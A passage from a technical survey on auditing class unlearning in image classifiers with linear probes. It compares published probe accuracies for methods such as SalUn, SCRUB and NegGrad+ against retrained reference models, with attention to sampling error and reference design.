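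An all-class probe can also detect forget-class information that a forget-against-rest probe misses. A forget-against-rest probe divides the feature space with one flat boundary, while an all-class probe can draw a separate boundary between the forget class and each other class. Suppose the forget class sits in the centre of a triangle with a retain class at each corner. No single line separates the centre from all three corners, but an all-class probe can use a different line for each corner. A low score from a forget-against-rest probe is therefore weaker evidence that the class information is gone.

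Probe results are hard to compare when a paper describes the probe only briefly. Habbati and colleagues report 92.5% probe accuracy for SalUn on CIFAR-100, using logistic regression across all classes. This is well above the 72 to 74% of retain-class images that their retrained networks labelled correctly, and above the 77.80% that Gao and colleagues' probe reached for SalUn on the same dataset. Easy forget classes, class weights or the use of training images could each explain the higher figure. Comparing Habbati and colleagues' models with each other is more informative than the 92.5% itself.

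### Amount of data, training length and scaling

With 512 features and a bias, a linear classifier can fit any two-way labelling of up to 513 images, unless their feature vectors are affinely dependent. Perfect accuracy on a small training set is therefore not evidence of residual class information. A large training set, on the other hand, lets the probe find even weak signals. Gao and colleagues used all the training data, which is 5,000 images per class for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Residual class information is about how easily someone can extract the class, and two models that reach the same accuracy with 5,000 images per class may differ widely with 10. It's therefore useful to repeat the probe with, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 images per class.

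Stopping the probe's training too early lowers its score, and can do so more for some models than for others. For example, when a probe is trained by gradient descent on squared error, each step multiplies the error along a feature direction with variance λ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. Ten epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 are about 3,900 steps. With η = 0.001, only 2% of the error then remains along a direction with variance 1, but 96% remains along a direction with variance 0.01, so the probe barely uses the second direction even if it separates the classes well.

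Yong and colleagues trained their probe for ten epochs at that learning rate. This was adequate for the original model, where the probe scored 98.2%. But the original model had learned to spread its classes far apart, which gives the class directions a large variance. Retraining doesn't teach a network to do this for the forget class, so short training may partly explain why their probe scored so low on that class in the retrained network. Probing the original model is still a useful first check, because the probe's accuracy should match the model's own. Gao and colleagues' probe passes, scoring 94.02% compared with the model's 93.98%. After this check, the auditor should train the probe on each model until its loss on validation images stops falling.

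Regularisation, a penalty on large probe weights, has a similar effect to early stopping because it limits the probe's use of directions with low variance. Its effect also depends on the scale of the features. If unlearning shrinks every feature to a tenth of its size, the probe needs weights ten times as large to produce the same scores, and a squared penalty on them becomes a hundred times as large. The forget probe accuracy could then fall even though the arrangement of the points has not changed. Standardising each feature to mean zero and variance one, with statistics from the probe's training images, removes this dependence on scale. However, it can magnify noise in features that hardly vary, which is a reason to keep some penalty and choose its strength on validation images. The auditor should try the same range of strengths for every model.

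### Sampling error

If a probe labels a share p of n test images correctly, the standard error of that share is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

A CIFAR-100 class has 100 test images, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of 4 points and a 95% interval of roughly 72 to 88%. A CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, which reduces the standard error at 80% to 1.3 points. Tiny-ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of nearly 7 points.

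Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than testing them on separate samples, because images that are easy or hard for both cancel out. Suppose that, out of 100 images, only the first probe is right on 7 and only the second is right on 3. Their accuracies differ by 4 points, with a standard error of about 3. If each probe were tested on a separate sample of 100 images, the standard error would be nearly 6.

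Probe accuracy also varies between classes and training runs. Gao and colleagues removed five CIFAR-100 classes in turn, and even for the original model, forget probe accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.64 points across those classes. An auditor should therefore compare models class by class before averaging. A small sample will often show no significant difference between two models, so that result alone does not establish that they are equally decodable. Habbati and colleagues instead set a margin of 5 points in advance and tested whether the true difference was smaller.

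### Results for standard unlearning methods

Gao and colleagues ran the most complete comparison of standard methods under one probe. They removed each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn from a ResNet-18. The table gives average test accuracies in percent and, for the forget probe, the standard deviation over the ten classes. The last column gives the share of forget-class images closest to their own class mean.

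| Model | Output forget accuracy | Forget probe accuracy | Retain probe accuracy | Nearest-mean forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 94.02 ± 3.54 | 94.02 | 93.99 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 92.57 ± 3.23 | 93.05 | 93.70 |
| Random Label | 0.00 | 92.49 ± 3.70 | 92.65 | 80.25 |
| Fine-tuning | 47.67 | 89.71 ± 5.08 | 93.94 | 89.63 |
| UNSIR | 0.48 | 85.29 ± 7.14 | 89.71 | 62.72 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 74.79 ± 8.03 | 91.71 | 55.30 |
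| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 67.09 ± 4.88 | 92.14 | 52.00 |
| SVD | 0.00 | 61.80 ± 4.21 | 90.44 | 34.54 |

Five methods have zero output forget accuracy, but their forget probe accuracies differ by 31 points. After Random Label and SalUn, a new linear layer recognises the class almost as well as it does in the original model. These two results fit Gao and colleagues' summary that linear probing recovers near-original accuracy, but the results for SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD on this dataset don't, because probe accuracy fell by between 19 and 32 points.

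Not all of the remaining accuracy is evidence that information from the forget set survived, since the retrained network scored 77.35% under the same probe. Random Label and SalUn exceed that score by about 15 points, while SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD fall below it.

The pattern is less clear on the larger datasets. For one CIFAR-100 class, forget probe accuracy was 75.00% on the original model and ranged from 67.00% (SVD) to 79.00% (Random Label) on the unlearned models. With five classes and standard deviations of 10 to 16 points, Random Label's apparent gain is probably noise. When Gao and colleagues removed ten CIFAR-100 classes together, probe accuracy fell from 75.90% to 62.32% after NegGrad+ and to 72.08% after Random Label. For twenty Tiny-ImageNet classes, it fell from 66.08% to 54.68% and 57.82% respectively. In every case, the probe still classified most of the images correctly.

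Gao and colleagues also tracked one run of Random Label removing the airplane class of CIFAR-10. Output forget accuracy dropped almost to zero within the first few iterations, but the accuracies of the linear probe and the nearest-mean rule hardly changed throughout the run. Zero forget accuracy is therefore a poor signal for when to stop unlearning, though training for longer did not help in this run either. This is likely because random labels pull the features of similar airplanes in different directions, and these pulls largely cancel out once the head spreads its predictions over the wrong classes. This run covers only one class and one method, so other methods might change the features later in training.

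The vision transformers (ViT-S/16) scored even higher. For one CIFAR-10 class, the forget probe accuracy was 98.17% in the original model and 98.64% after Random Label. For ten CIFAR-100 classes, it was 90.08% in the original model, 88.32% after Random Label and 82.98% after NegGrad+. But these networks started from ImageNet weights, and the one retrained without the CIFAR-10 class still scored 97.71%. Almost all of the 98.64% after Random Label is therefore to be expected from pretraining.

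Habbati and colleagues partly confirm this with separately trained ResNet-18s. They compared SalUn's mask with a random mask of the same size and with no mask. On CIFAR-10, the probe's scores for the three versions differed by at most 0.2 points, with SalUn at 98.0%. This agrees with the nearly equal scores of SalUn and Random Label in Gao and colleagues' comparison. Habbati and colleagues then froze the head and the last block of the encoder, so that only earlier layers could change. Output forget accuracy still fell to between 0 and 4%, so the features had changed, but a new linear probe on them still scored 96.8%.

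### Class means and few-example prototypes

The nearest-class-mean rule needs no optimiser. The auditor averages the features of each class's training images, including the forget class, and assigns each test image to the closest average. This is also a linear classifier. The squared distance from h(x) to a class mean μ_c is

‖h(x)‖² − 2 μ_c · h(x) + ‖μ_c‖²

and the first term is the same for every class. Choosing the nearest mean is therefore the same as using a head with weights 2μ_c and biases −‖μ_c‖². There is no learning rate, training length or penalty to choose, so the result is easy to reproduce.

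A high nearest-mean accuracy shows that the forget class still forms a recognisable cluster, but a trained probe may succeed even when nearest-mean accuracy is low. The nearest-mean rule treats all feature directions alike, whereas a trained probe can ignore noisy ones. Suppose the means of two classes differ by 4 along a feature with a standard deviation of 10 and by 2 along a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5. The nearest-mean rule is right about 60% of the time because it gives the noisy first feature too much influence, while a classifier that uses only the second feature is right about 98% of the time. This is consistent with the results for SVD, where nearest-mean accuracy is 34.54% and the trained probe reaches 61.80%.

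A prototype test uses even fewer labels. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2025) average the features of a few forget-class images and use this average, called a prototype, as the class's weights in a linear classifier. They report that one image can be enough. This is more worrying than the same result from a probe trained on 5,000 labelled images, because a person with one photograph could achieve it. With so few images, the probe also has little opportunity to learn the class from its own training data.

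Habbati and colleagues built prototypes from five images and repeated the test with different sets of five. On CIFAR-10, the prototype recognised 93.2% of held-out forget-class images after SalUn, compared with 41.5% in the retrained network and 25.5% in an untrained one. The untrained network's score indicates how much simple colour and texture contribute.

On CIFAR-100, the prototype's accuracy after SalUn was only 25.5%, the same as in the retrained network and close to the untrained network's 22.4%. An auditor who ran only this test might conclude that SalUn had removed the class, but Habbati and colleagues' trained probe still scored 92.5%. The prototype results also varied between random seeds, by 20 to 44 points for some classes. Habbati and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes, rather than ten, to determine whether two methods were equivalent on this measure.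 On datasets with many similar classes, the prototype test is better at showing that class information remains than at showing that it has been removed.

### Control tasks

Dehghani and colleagues warn that when a probe is trained on labelled forget-class images, the labels may let it construct a new region for the class even if unlearning has left little structure behind. It is therefore unclear what the probe's accuracy measures. Researchers who probe language models have long faced a related problem, since a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn almost any task from features that merely identify the input.

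Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the features of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can do well only by recognising the words and memorising their tags. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

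A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but could memorise much more, which is a good reason to start with a linear probe. Limiting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 raised selectivity to 33.0, with scores of 97.0% and 64.0%. Smaller training sets and weight penalties also raised selectivity in some settings, but dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and early stopping did not reliably do so.

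Images have no equivalent of a repeated word, so an auditor can adapt the method by shuffling the class labels of the probe's training images and training again with the same settings. Accuracy on those training images measures how much the probe can memorise. Accuracy on held-out images should be at chance, and a higher figure suggests a mistake, such as near-duplicate photographs in both sets.

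Shuffling labels within groups can test whether a probe relies on a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching a given hidden state into a language model will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position and trains a new probe with the same penalty. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat this control. For airplanes, the confound might be a blue background. The auditor could group images by background colour, shuffle the airplane labels within each group and train a new probe. If it scores almost as well as the original, the original is mostly detecting background colour.

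In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues object to the original design because the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), keep the original design's concern but replace accuracy with description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the features. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule produces a longer description, even if its final accuracy is high. Description length suits unlearning well because it measures how hard the class is to extract.

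No control task can establish where the class information came from, because that requires the same probe on a retrained model.

### What a low score means

A forget probe accuracy near chance means one linear classifier, with one set of training choices, failed to find the class. A nonlinear classifier may still succeed, as in the earlier example of forget-class points inside a ring. Adding a hidden layer to the probe tests for this, although Hewitt and Liang's results show that such a probe needs a control more than a linear one does.

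A method can also lower forget probe accuracy by damaging all the features. In Yong and colleagues' experiments, UNSIR brought forget accuracy to zero but left only 27.55% accuracy on the retain classes. The features of retain-class images had almost no similarity to those of retrained networks, so the damage was not limited to the head. Low forget probe accuracy for such a model would not show that the method had targeted the forget class.

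Retain probe accuracy helps show whether unlearning has damaged the features in general. In Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, NegGrad+ lowered forget probe accuracy by 27 points and retain probe accuracy by only 2, so the loss was specific to the forget class. For one Tiny-ImageNet class, the same method lowered forget probe accuracy by 2.8 points and retain probe accuracy by 4.7, so the small loss on the forget class looks like a side effect of general damage.

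A small fall in retain probe accuracy can also have a harmless cause. If unlearning mixes airplanes with birds, an all-class probe will label some birds as airplanes, even if the features still separate birds well from the other retain classes. The auditor can check by training another probe on the retain classes alone. If its accuracy matches that of a retain-only probe trained on the original model's features, the features still separate the retain classes as well as before, and the fall in the all-class probe's accuracy comes from confusion with the forget class.

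## Comparing the probe with a model that never saw the class

A network trained on trucks, ships and birds learns features such as wings, metal surfaces and open sky, which also help identify airplanes. A linear probe can therefore usually identify the forget class from the features of a model retrained without airplanes, so an unlearned model's probe score is hard to interpret without the retrained model's score for comparison.

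### Probe scores of retrained models

Gao and colleagues retrained networks from random weights for each choice of forget classes and probed them the same way as the unlearned ones. The table gives average test accuracies in percent for ResNet-18 on the two CIFAR datasets and ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet. "Retain output" is the accuracy of the retrained model's own head on the retain classes.

| Classes removed | Forget probe, original model | Forget probe, retrained model | Retain output, retrained model | Retain probe, retrained model |
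|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one | 94.02 | 77.35 | 94.74 | 90.49 |
| CIFAR-10, three | 94.00 | 67.33 | 95.37 | 85.64 |
| CIFAR-100, one | 75.00 | 85.20 | 76.01 | 74.09 |
| CIFAR-100, ten | 75.90 | 60.94 | 76.50 | 69.34 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, one | 60.80 | 46.40 | 66.52 | 65.90 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, twenty | 66.08 | 30.36 | 66.38 | 65.21 |

Even the lowest score, 30.36%, is far above the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 classes. The retrained model's score falls as more classes are removed, probably because it has fewer related classes to learn from. Each set of ten CIFAR-100 classes consisted of two groups of related classes. One set contained bears, lions, tigers, wolves and other large animals, so the retrained network's features had to separate lions from tigers even though the network had not trained on either animal or on their closest relatives.

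For a single CIFAR-100 class, the retrained model scores 10.2 points higher than the original, which was trained on the class. This may be chance. Gao and colleagues tested only five classes, and their accuracies had standard deviations of 5.89 points for the retrained models and 11.64 for the original. If the two sets of scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5.8 points. The order also reverses under the nearest-class-mean rule, with 70.40% for the retrained model and 75.00% for the original. For a single Tiny-ImageNet class, the retrained model scores 11 points above the original with the nearest-class-mean rule but 14 points below it with the trained probe.

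Gao and colleagues trained the probe on the full training set, which may also favour the retrained model. An encoder's features form tight clusters for the retain-class images it was trained on but are more scattered for new images. The retrained encoder was not trained on the forget class, so its features for that class are scattered even in the training set. A probe can then learn to treat scattered features as a sign of the forget class. On test images, it would find most forget-class images but also assign some retain-class images to the forget class.

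The retain accuracies are consistent with this explanation. On CIFAR-100, the probe labels 74.09% of retain-class test images correctly, compared with 76.01% for the retrained model's head. The difference is about 190 of 9,900 images. If the probe assigned most of them to the forget class, its false positives outnumbered the 85 forget-class images it identified correctly. Gao and colleagues do not report false positive rates, so the explanation is only plausible. An auditor can check it by counting the false positives and by training the probe on half of the test images.

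### Different scores for the same task

Two other groups measured much lower scores for a ResNet-18 retrained without one CIFAR-10 class. Yong and colleagues trained a linear probe, which scored 45.14%. Jeon and colleagues replaced each model's head with a randomly initialised one, froze the encoder and trained the new head on 2% of the training data. For ResNet-18 this is equivalent to training a linear probe, and the retrained model reached at most 41%.

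| | Gao and colleagues | Yong and colleagues | Jeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model's score | 77.35% | 45.14% | at most 41% |
| Images used to train the probe | all 50,000 training images | all 50,000 training images | 1,000 random training images |
| Forget-class images scored | test images | the forget set itself | test images |
| Encoder's starting weights | random | pretrained on CIFAR-100 | random |
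| Encoder training | 200 epochs, learning rate 0.01 | up to 50 epochs, learning rate 0.01 | 300 epochs, learning rate 0.1 |

The small probe training set is an obvious possible cause of the low score in Jeon and colleagues' experiment. It had only about 100 images per class for a classifier with 512 inputs. It also limits the number of training steps, since 1,000 images make only eight batches of 128 per epoch. Training the encoder for a long time could also have contributed. As a network approaches neural collapse on nine retain classes, the features of its training images vary mainly along the eight directions that separate those classes, and features that would help with a tenth class may weaken.

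The low score in Yong and colleagues' experiment is harder to explain, because two of their choices should have raised it. First, they scored the probe on the same images they used to train it. Second, they describe their retrained models as trained from scratch, but the CIFAR-10 networks started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100 for 30 epochs, which already contained features for 100 other classes. The choice of forget class is also unlikely to explain the 32-point gap. Yong and colleagues removed the airplane class, whereas Gao and colleagues averaged over all ten classes, but the standard deviation across those classes was only 4.55 points.

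The short training of their probe, described earlier, is a more likely cause. Gao and colleagues do not state how long they trained their own probe or what learning rate they used, so the two training setups cannot be compared directly.

Because the experiments differ in several ways at once, the published scores cannot show how much each choice matters. Running all three probes on the same retrained encoder would answer part of the question. Any difference between those scores would come from the probes, and the rest of the published gap would come from the encoders.

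### Excess probe accuracy

Excess probe accuracy is a model's forget probe accuracy minus that of the retrained model under the same probe:

E(u) = A(u) − A(r)

Here A(u) is the forget probe accuracy of the unlearned model and A(r) is that of the retrained model. A positive excess indicates residual class information, and a negative excess indicates over-forgetting, where the unlearned model's features contain less information about the forget class than the retrained model's. The table gives the excess in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies that Gao and colleagues report.

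| Model | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-10, three classes | CIFAR-100, one class | CIFAR-100, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +16.7 | +26.7 | −10.2 | +15.0 |
| SalUn | +15.2 | +22.3 | −7.4 | +11.7 |
| Random Label | +15.1 | +22.9 | −6.2 | +11.1 |
| Fine-tuning | +12.4 | +23.1 | −11.4 | +13.6 |
| UNSIR | +7.9 | +3.3 | −11.6 | +6.7 |
| SCRUB | −2.6 | +10.9 | −12.8 | +6.0 |
| NegGrad+ | −10.3 | +6.6 | −18.0 | +1.4 |
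| SVD | −15.6 | +16.3 | −18.2 | +13.1 |

For one CIFAR-10 class, SalUn is 15.2 points above the retrained model and the original model is 16.7 above, so SalUn removed almost none of the advantage that training on the forget set had given the probe. The standard error for SalUn is about 1.8 points if the classes are treated as independent samples, so chance is not a plausible explanation. SCRUB is 2.6 points below the retrained model with a standard error of 2.9, so the probe detects no difference between them. NegGrad+ is 10.3 points below with a standard error of 2.1, which clearly indicates over-forgetting.

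These results do not hold for the removal of several classes. SCRUB and NegGrad+ have no positive excess when they remove one CIFAR-10 class, but excesses of 10.9 and 6.6 points when they remove three. NegGrad+'s forget probe accuracy rises from 67.09% to 73.91%, while the retrained model's falls by 10 points. An audit of single-class removal is therefore weak evidence of how the same method performs on a group of classes. SVD also has a large excess for three and ten classes, but its failure is already visible in the ordinary output, since the model still labels more than half of the forget-class images correctly.

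It is tempting to express the excess as a share of what the original model had:

R(u) = (A(u) − A(r)) / (A(o) − A(r))

where A(o) is the original model's forget probe accuracy. For SalUn on one CIFAR-10 class this gives 15.2/16.7, or 91%, which is easy to interpret. On one CIFAR-100 class, however, both differences are negative. The ratio for SalUn is −7.4/−10.2, or 73%, which looks like substantial residual information although SalUn scores lower than the retrained model. NegGrad+ gets 176%, even though its forget probe accuracy is among the lowest of all the methods. The ratio has no meaning when the original model has no positive excess, and it is unstable when the excess is small. An auditor should report the difference itself and add the ratio only if the original model's excess is well above its standard error.

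SalUn's negative excess on CIFAR-100 does not show that it removed the class. The standard error of that excess is about 7.7 points, so the true excess could still be positive by several points. If even the original model shows no excess, this experiment cannot detect the forget set's influence, and any unlearning method would pass it.

Yong and colleagues report probe results for several other methods. POUR-P projects the final features to remove the forget class, and POUR-D is a version that trains the encoder.

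| Model | Forget probe accuracy | Excess | Retain probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.20 | +53.1 | 98.11 |
| POUR-P | 83.38 | +38.2 | 98.10 |
| Amnesiac | 74.68 | +29.5 | 97.45 |
| SSD | 70.24 | +25.1 | 97.37 |
| POUR-D | 70.24 | +25.1 | 96.50 |
| UNSIR | 54.18 | +9.0 | 23.91 |
| Boundary Shrink | 49.38 | +4.2 | 85.19 |
| SCRUB | 46.02 | +0.9 | 98.08 |
| Retrained | 45.14 | 0 | 98.26 |

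Amnesiac, SSD and the two POUR methods reduce output forget accuracy to zero or almost zero, yet their forget probe accuracies are at least 25 points above the retrained model's. With 5,000 images, sampling error is below one point, but Yong and colleagues give one figure per model without a spread over training runs, so differences of a few points are not reliable. UNSIR and Boundary Shrink have only a small excess over the retrained model, but they also damage the retain classes. The probe accuracies were measured on the forget set rather than held-out images, so part of the excess could arise because the encoders were trained on those images.

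The excess is more useful than the raw score, as SCRUB's results show. Its forget probe accuracy is 74.79% in Gao and colleagues' experiment and 46.02% in Yong and colleagues', a difference of 29 points. Its excess is −2.6 in the first and +0.9 in the second, so SCRUB is about equal to retraining for one CIFAR-10 class in both experiments.

Even after the retrained model's score is subtracted, the result still depends on the probe. With 1,000 training images for the new head, Jeon and colleagues measured scores of more than 82% for SalUn and Random Label and at most 41% for the retrained model. That excess of over 41 points compares with about 15 for the same methods when Gao and colleagues used 50,000 images. Habbati and colleagues found a similar contrast for SalUn, with an excess of about 52 points for their five-image prototype and 6 for their logistic regression.

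A likely reason is that training on the forget set gathers the class into a compact cluster, which a classifier can find from a few examples. In the retrained model, the information that identifies the class is spread over more feature directions, and a classifier needs many examples to combine them. With enough labelled images, a classifier does about as well on the retrained model's features. The excess can therefore be small with 50,000 images and large with 100 or 1,000. In that case, someone with few labelled images can still extract the class much more easily from the unlearned model's features, so an audit should report the number of images along with the excess.

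### Building the reference

The retrained model should have the same architecture, data augmentation, optimiser, learning rate schedule and stopping rule as the original, and differ only in the missing forget set. Published comparisons do not always meet this standard. Gao and colleagues say that their retrained models follow the original's settings, but they list 300 epochs for the original ResNet-18 and 200 for the retrained one. For Tiny-ImageNet they list 300 and 150, with different batch sizes. If longer training weakens the features that transfer to new classes, a shorter run would raise the retrained model's probe score and make the unlearned model's excess over it too small.

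Removing data also shortens each epoch. Without one of ten equally large classes, the same number of epochs contains 10% fewer training steps. The effect is probably small for one class but grows when an operator removes many. The auditor can keep either the number of epochs or the number of steps the same, as long as the report states which.

The auditor should use the same images and probe settings for every model. Each forget class also needs its own reference, because some classes are easier to recognise from transferred features than others.

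One retrained model is not enough to judge a small excess. Retraining with another random seed gives a different probe score, and the auditor has to know how different. If K retrained models have an average score m and a standard deviation s, then a 95% prediction interval for the score of one further retrained model is approximately

m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/K)

where t comes from Student's t-distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose the average is 77% and the standard deviation is 2 points. With ten retrained models the interval is 77 ± 4.7 points, while with three it is 77 ± 9.9. An unlearned model at 84% would stand out against ten references but not against three.

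The formula assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed. Ranking the unlearned model's score against those of retrained reference models is simpler and avoids this assumption. If the unlearned model were no different from another retrained model, it would have a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all of ten references. With nineteen references, the chance falls to 1 in 20. The standard deviations that Gao and colleagues report cannot replace these references, because they measure the spread across forget classes rather than across seeds for one class.

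Another useful check is to keep one retrained model out of the reference set and audit it as if it had been unlearned. If it shows an excess, the procedure is faulty, because the model never trained on the forget set. Yong and colleagues include this control when they calibrate measures of feature similarity on ten retrained models, but they compare the linear probe with only a single retrained score.

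The auditor should also compare retain probe accuracy and false positive rates, because a shift in the probe's decision boundary can raise forget accuracy while lowering retain accuracy. On CIFAR-10, SalUn's retain probe accuracy is 93.05%, compared with 90.49% for the retrained model, so its excess forget accuracy is not a result of assigning more images to the forget class.

### Choosing the starting weights

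Many models start from pretrained weights, which may already encode the forget class. The table shows the original model's forget probe accuracy minus the retrained model's, in percentage points, in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

| Classes removed | ResNet, random weights | Vision transformer, ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one | 16.7 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, three | 26.7 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ten | 15.0 | 2.3 |
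| Tiny-ImageNet, one | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, twenty | 35.7 | 4.2 |

The transformers also have a different architecture, use larger input images and were trained for only ten epochs, so the starting weights may not explain the whole difference. But after pretraining on ImageNet, training on the forget set can clearly add little to probe accuracy, because the transformer retrained without three CIFAR-10 classes still has a forget probe accuracy of 97.35% on them.

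The right starting weights for the reference model depend on what the auditor wants to know. To measure the influence of the forget set, the reference should start from the same pretrained weights as the original model and then train on the retain set. What pretraining contributed then cancels out, because both models share it. Random Label's excess over this reference is only 0.9 points for one CIFAR-10 class. An operator could fairly say that the probe finds little sign of the forget set, but not that the model can no longer distinguish the class.

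To test whether the model distinguishes the class better than a network that never saw it, an auditor needs a reference network that did not see the class in pretraining either. The reference must start from random weights or be pretrained on data with every image of the class removed. Checking the labels is not enough, because a photograph labelled "beach" may also show an airplane. The original and the reference will also differ in how much other data they have trained on, unless the auditor repeats the pretraining without the class. A network trained from random weights on CIFAR-10 alone is likely to have weaker features in general, so some of the model's advantage over it would come from pretraining on other data, not from images of the class.

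Using the wrong reference can make an auditor overestimate or underestimate what the model retains from the forget set. If the original model started from ImageNet weights and the reference from random weights, the auditor may blame the forget set for information that came from ImageNet. If both started from weights pretrained on the images that a person wants removed, the excess could be zero even though those images still influence the model. Yong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment is less problematic because their original and retrained models both started from CIFAR-100 weights, and CIFAR-100 has no airplane class.

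### When retraining is too expensive

Training reference models takes fairly little time on small datasets. Yong and colleagues trained their ten CIFAR-10 references in 3,519 seconds, just under an hour, on an A100 GPU and used them for all seven unlearning methods. Jeon and colleagues needed 44 hours to retrain one ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, so ten references would take more than 18 days on the same hardware.

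If the forget set entered the model only during fine-tuning, the auditor does not need to repeat the pretraining. Yong and colleagues suggest starting from the released pretrained weights and repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set. This gives a proper reference for the influence of the fine-tuning data and takes a small fraction of the compute needed for full retraining. The method does not work when the data to be removed were part of pretraining.

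A smaller network or a shorter training run takes even less compute, but its probe score may differ from that of a full-size retrained model. Scores for the same architecture on the same dataset span 36 points, which suggests that the error could be large. The auditor could reduce this risk by also training a small original model and applying the unlearning method to it. This gives a valid excess for the small models, but applying it to the large one assumes that the method behaves the same way at both sizes.

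The reference can also be any available unlearned model, as Jeon and colleagues note for their own measure of residual information. An auditor can then rank methods, but a score of zero only means that a method is no worse than the reference. For one CIFAR-10 class, using SalUn as the reference would give Random Label an excess of −0.1 points. Random Label would appear to retain no class information, although both methods are about 15 points above the retrained model.

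An auditor can also estimate transfer without retraining by probing for classes that the model is known never to have trained on. For a CIFAR-10 network, these could be classes from CIFAR-100. If the probe recognises them about as well as the forget class, a high forget probe accuracy is less suspicious. However, classes vary greatly in difficulty, so this gives only a rough estimate of what a retrained model would score. It is better suited to deciding whether a full comparison is worth running than to replacing one.

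### The objection that retraining is not a well-defined target

In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that matching a retrained model is an ill-posed goal for an important group of methods. They define retrain equivalence as a small average squared difference between the predictions of the unlearned and retrained models. Their objection concerns models trained in stages, such as a language model that first learns general text, then instructions, then safety rules. Two models trained on the same stages in different orders can end up with different weights.

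The proof uses linear regression with more parameters than data points. One model trains on dataset A and then B, the other on B and then A. Both then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent. If Δ₀ is the difference between their weights before unlearning, the difference after t steps is

Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX

where X contains the k forget-set inputs as rows, η is the learning rate and I is the identity matrix. In the directions that the forget-set inputs span, M is positive, so every step enlarges the difference. If M equals 0.1 in one such direction, the difference grows by 10% per step and is about 117 times as large after 50 steps. Eventually the two models' predictions are so far apart that they cannot both be close to the same retrained model. A method that uses only gradients from the forget set, and has no information about the order of training, therefore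 cannot succeed for both.

Yu and colleagues found a similar divergence in Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets and varied where the forget set came in the order. In the smallest Llama model, one epoch of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the unwanted responses by 7.9 when the forget set came first, but by only 0.18 when it came last.

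The theorem does not apply to fine-tuning, NegGrad+ or SCRUB, because Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use retain data. It could apply to pure gradient ascent on a classifier that started from pretrained weights. More importantly, it concerns whether an algorithm can reach the retrained model from every training history. An auditor has one unlearned model with one history, and can measure how far it is from a reference even if no algorithm could have removed the difference. Zero excess is also a much weaker condition than retrain equivalence, because two models can disagree on many individual images and still have the same forget probe accuracy.

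Even when the order of training is fixed, each random seed gives a different retrained model. Yong and colleagues therefore use a population of retrained models as the reference, so an unlearned model does not have to match any one of them. This agrees with Golatkar and colleagues' definition of forgetting, which compares distributions rather than individual models.

A population of reference models accounts for variation between random seeds, but not for an unknown training history. If the operator has no record of the order of the stages, the auditor can train references in every plausible order, but the wider range of reference scores makes a small excess harder to detect. Mixing references from different training recipes would widen the range even more. Published scores for a ResNet-18 retrained without one CIFAR-10 class run from 41% or less to 91.8%, and almost every unlearned model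 would fall within that range. The references should therefore follow the operator's recipe as closely as the records allow, and differ only in what the records don't specify.

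## Measuring what remains across layers

Excess probe accuracy compares two models at one layer with one kind of classifier. A clearly positive excess shows residual class information, but a small or negative one is harder to interpret. The class may still be easy to find at an earlier layer or with a nonlinear classifier. The features may also differ from those of a retrained model in ways that do not affect the probe. An auditor who wants to rule these out needs further measures. Some estimate how much class information a larger classifier can extract at several layers, and others compare how the features are arranged with their arrangement in retrained models.

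### What counts as information

Mutual information is the standard measure of how much the features Z reveal about a label Y:

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y before seeing the features Z, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Let Y be 1 for forget-class images and 0 for all others. If the two groups are equally large, H(Y) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). If the forget class makes up a tenth of the images, H(Y) is 0.33 nats.

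Exact mutual information is almost useless for judging unlearning. An encoder in evaluation mode is deterministic, so it loses information about Y only where it maps a forget-class image and a retain-class image to exactly the same features. This almost never happens with 512 decimal numbers per image, so the original, unlearned, retrained and even untrained networks keep nearly all of the information. Moving two classes a thousand times closer together would not change the mutual information, as long as their points stay distinct.

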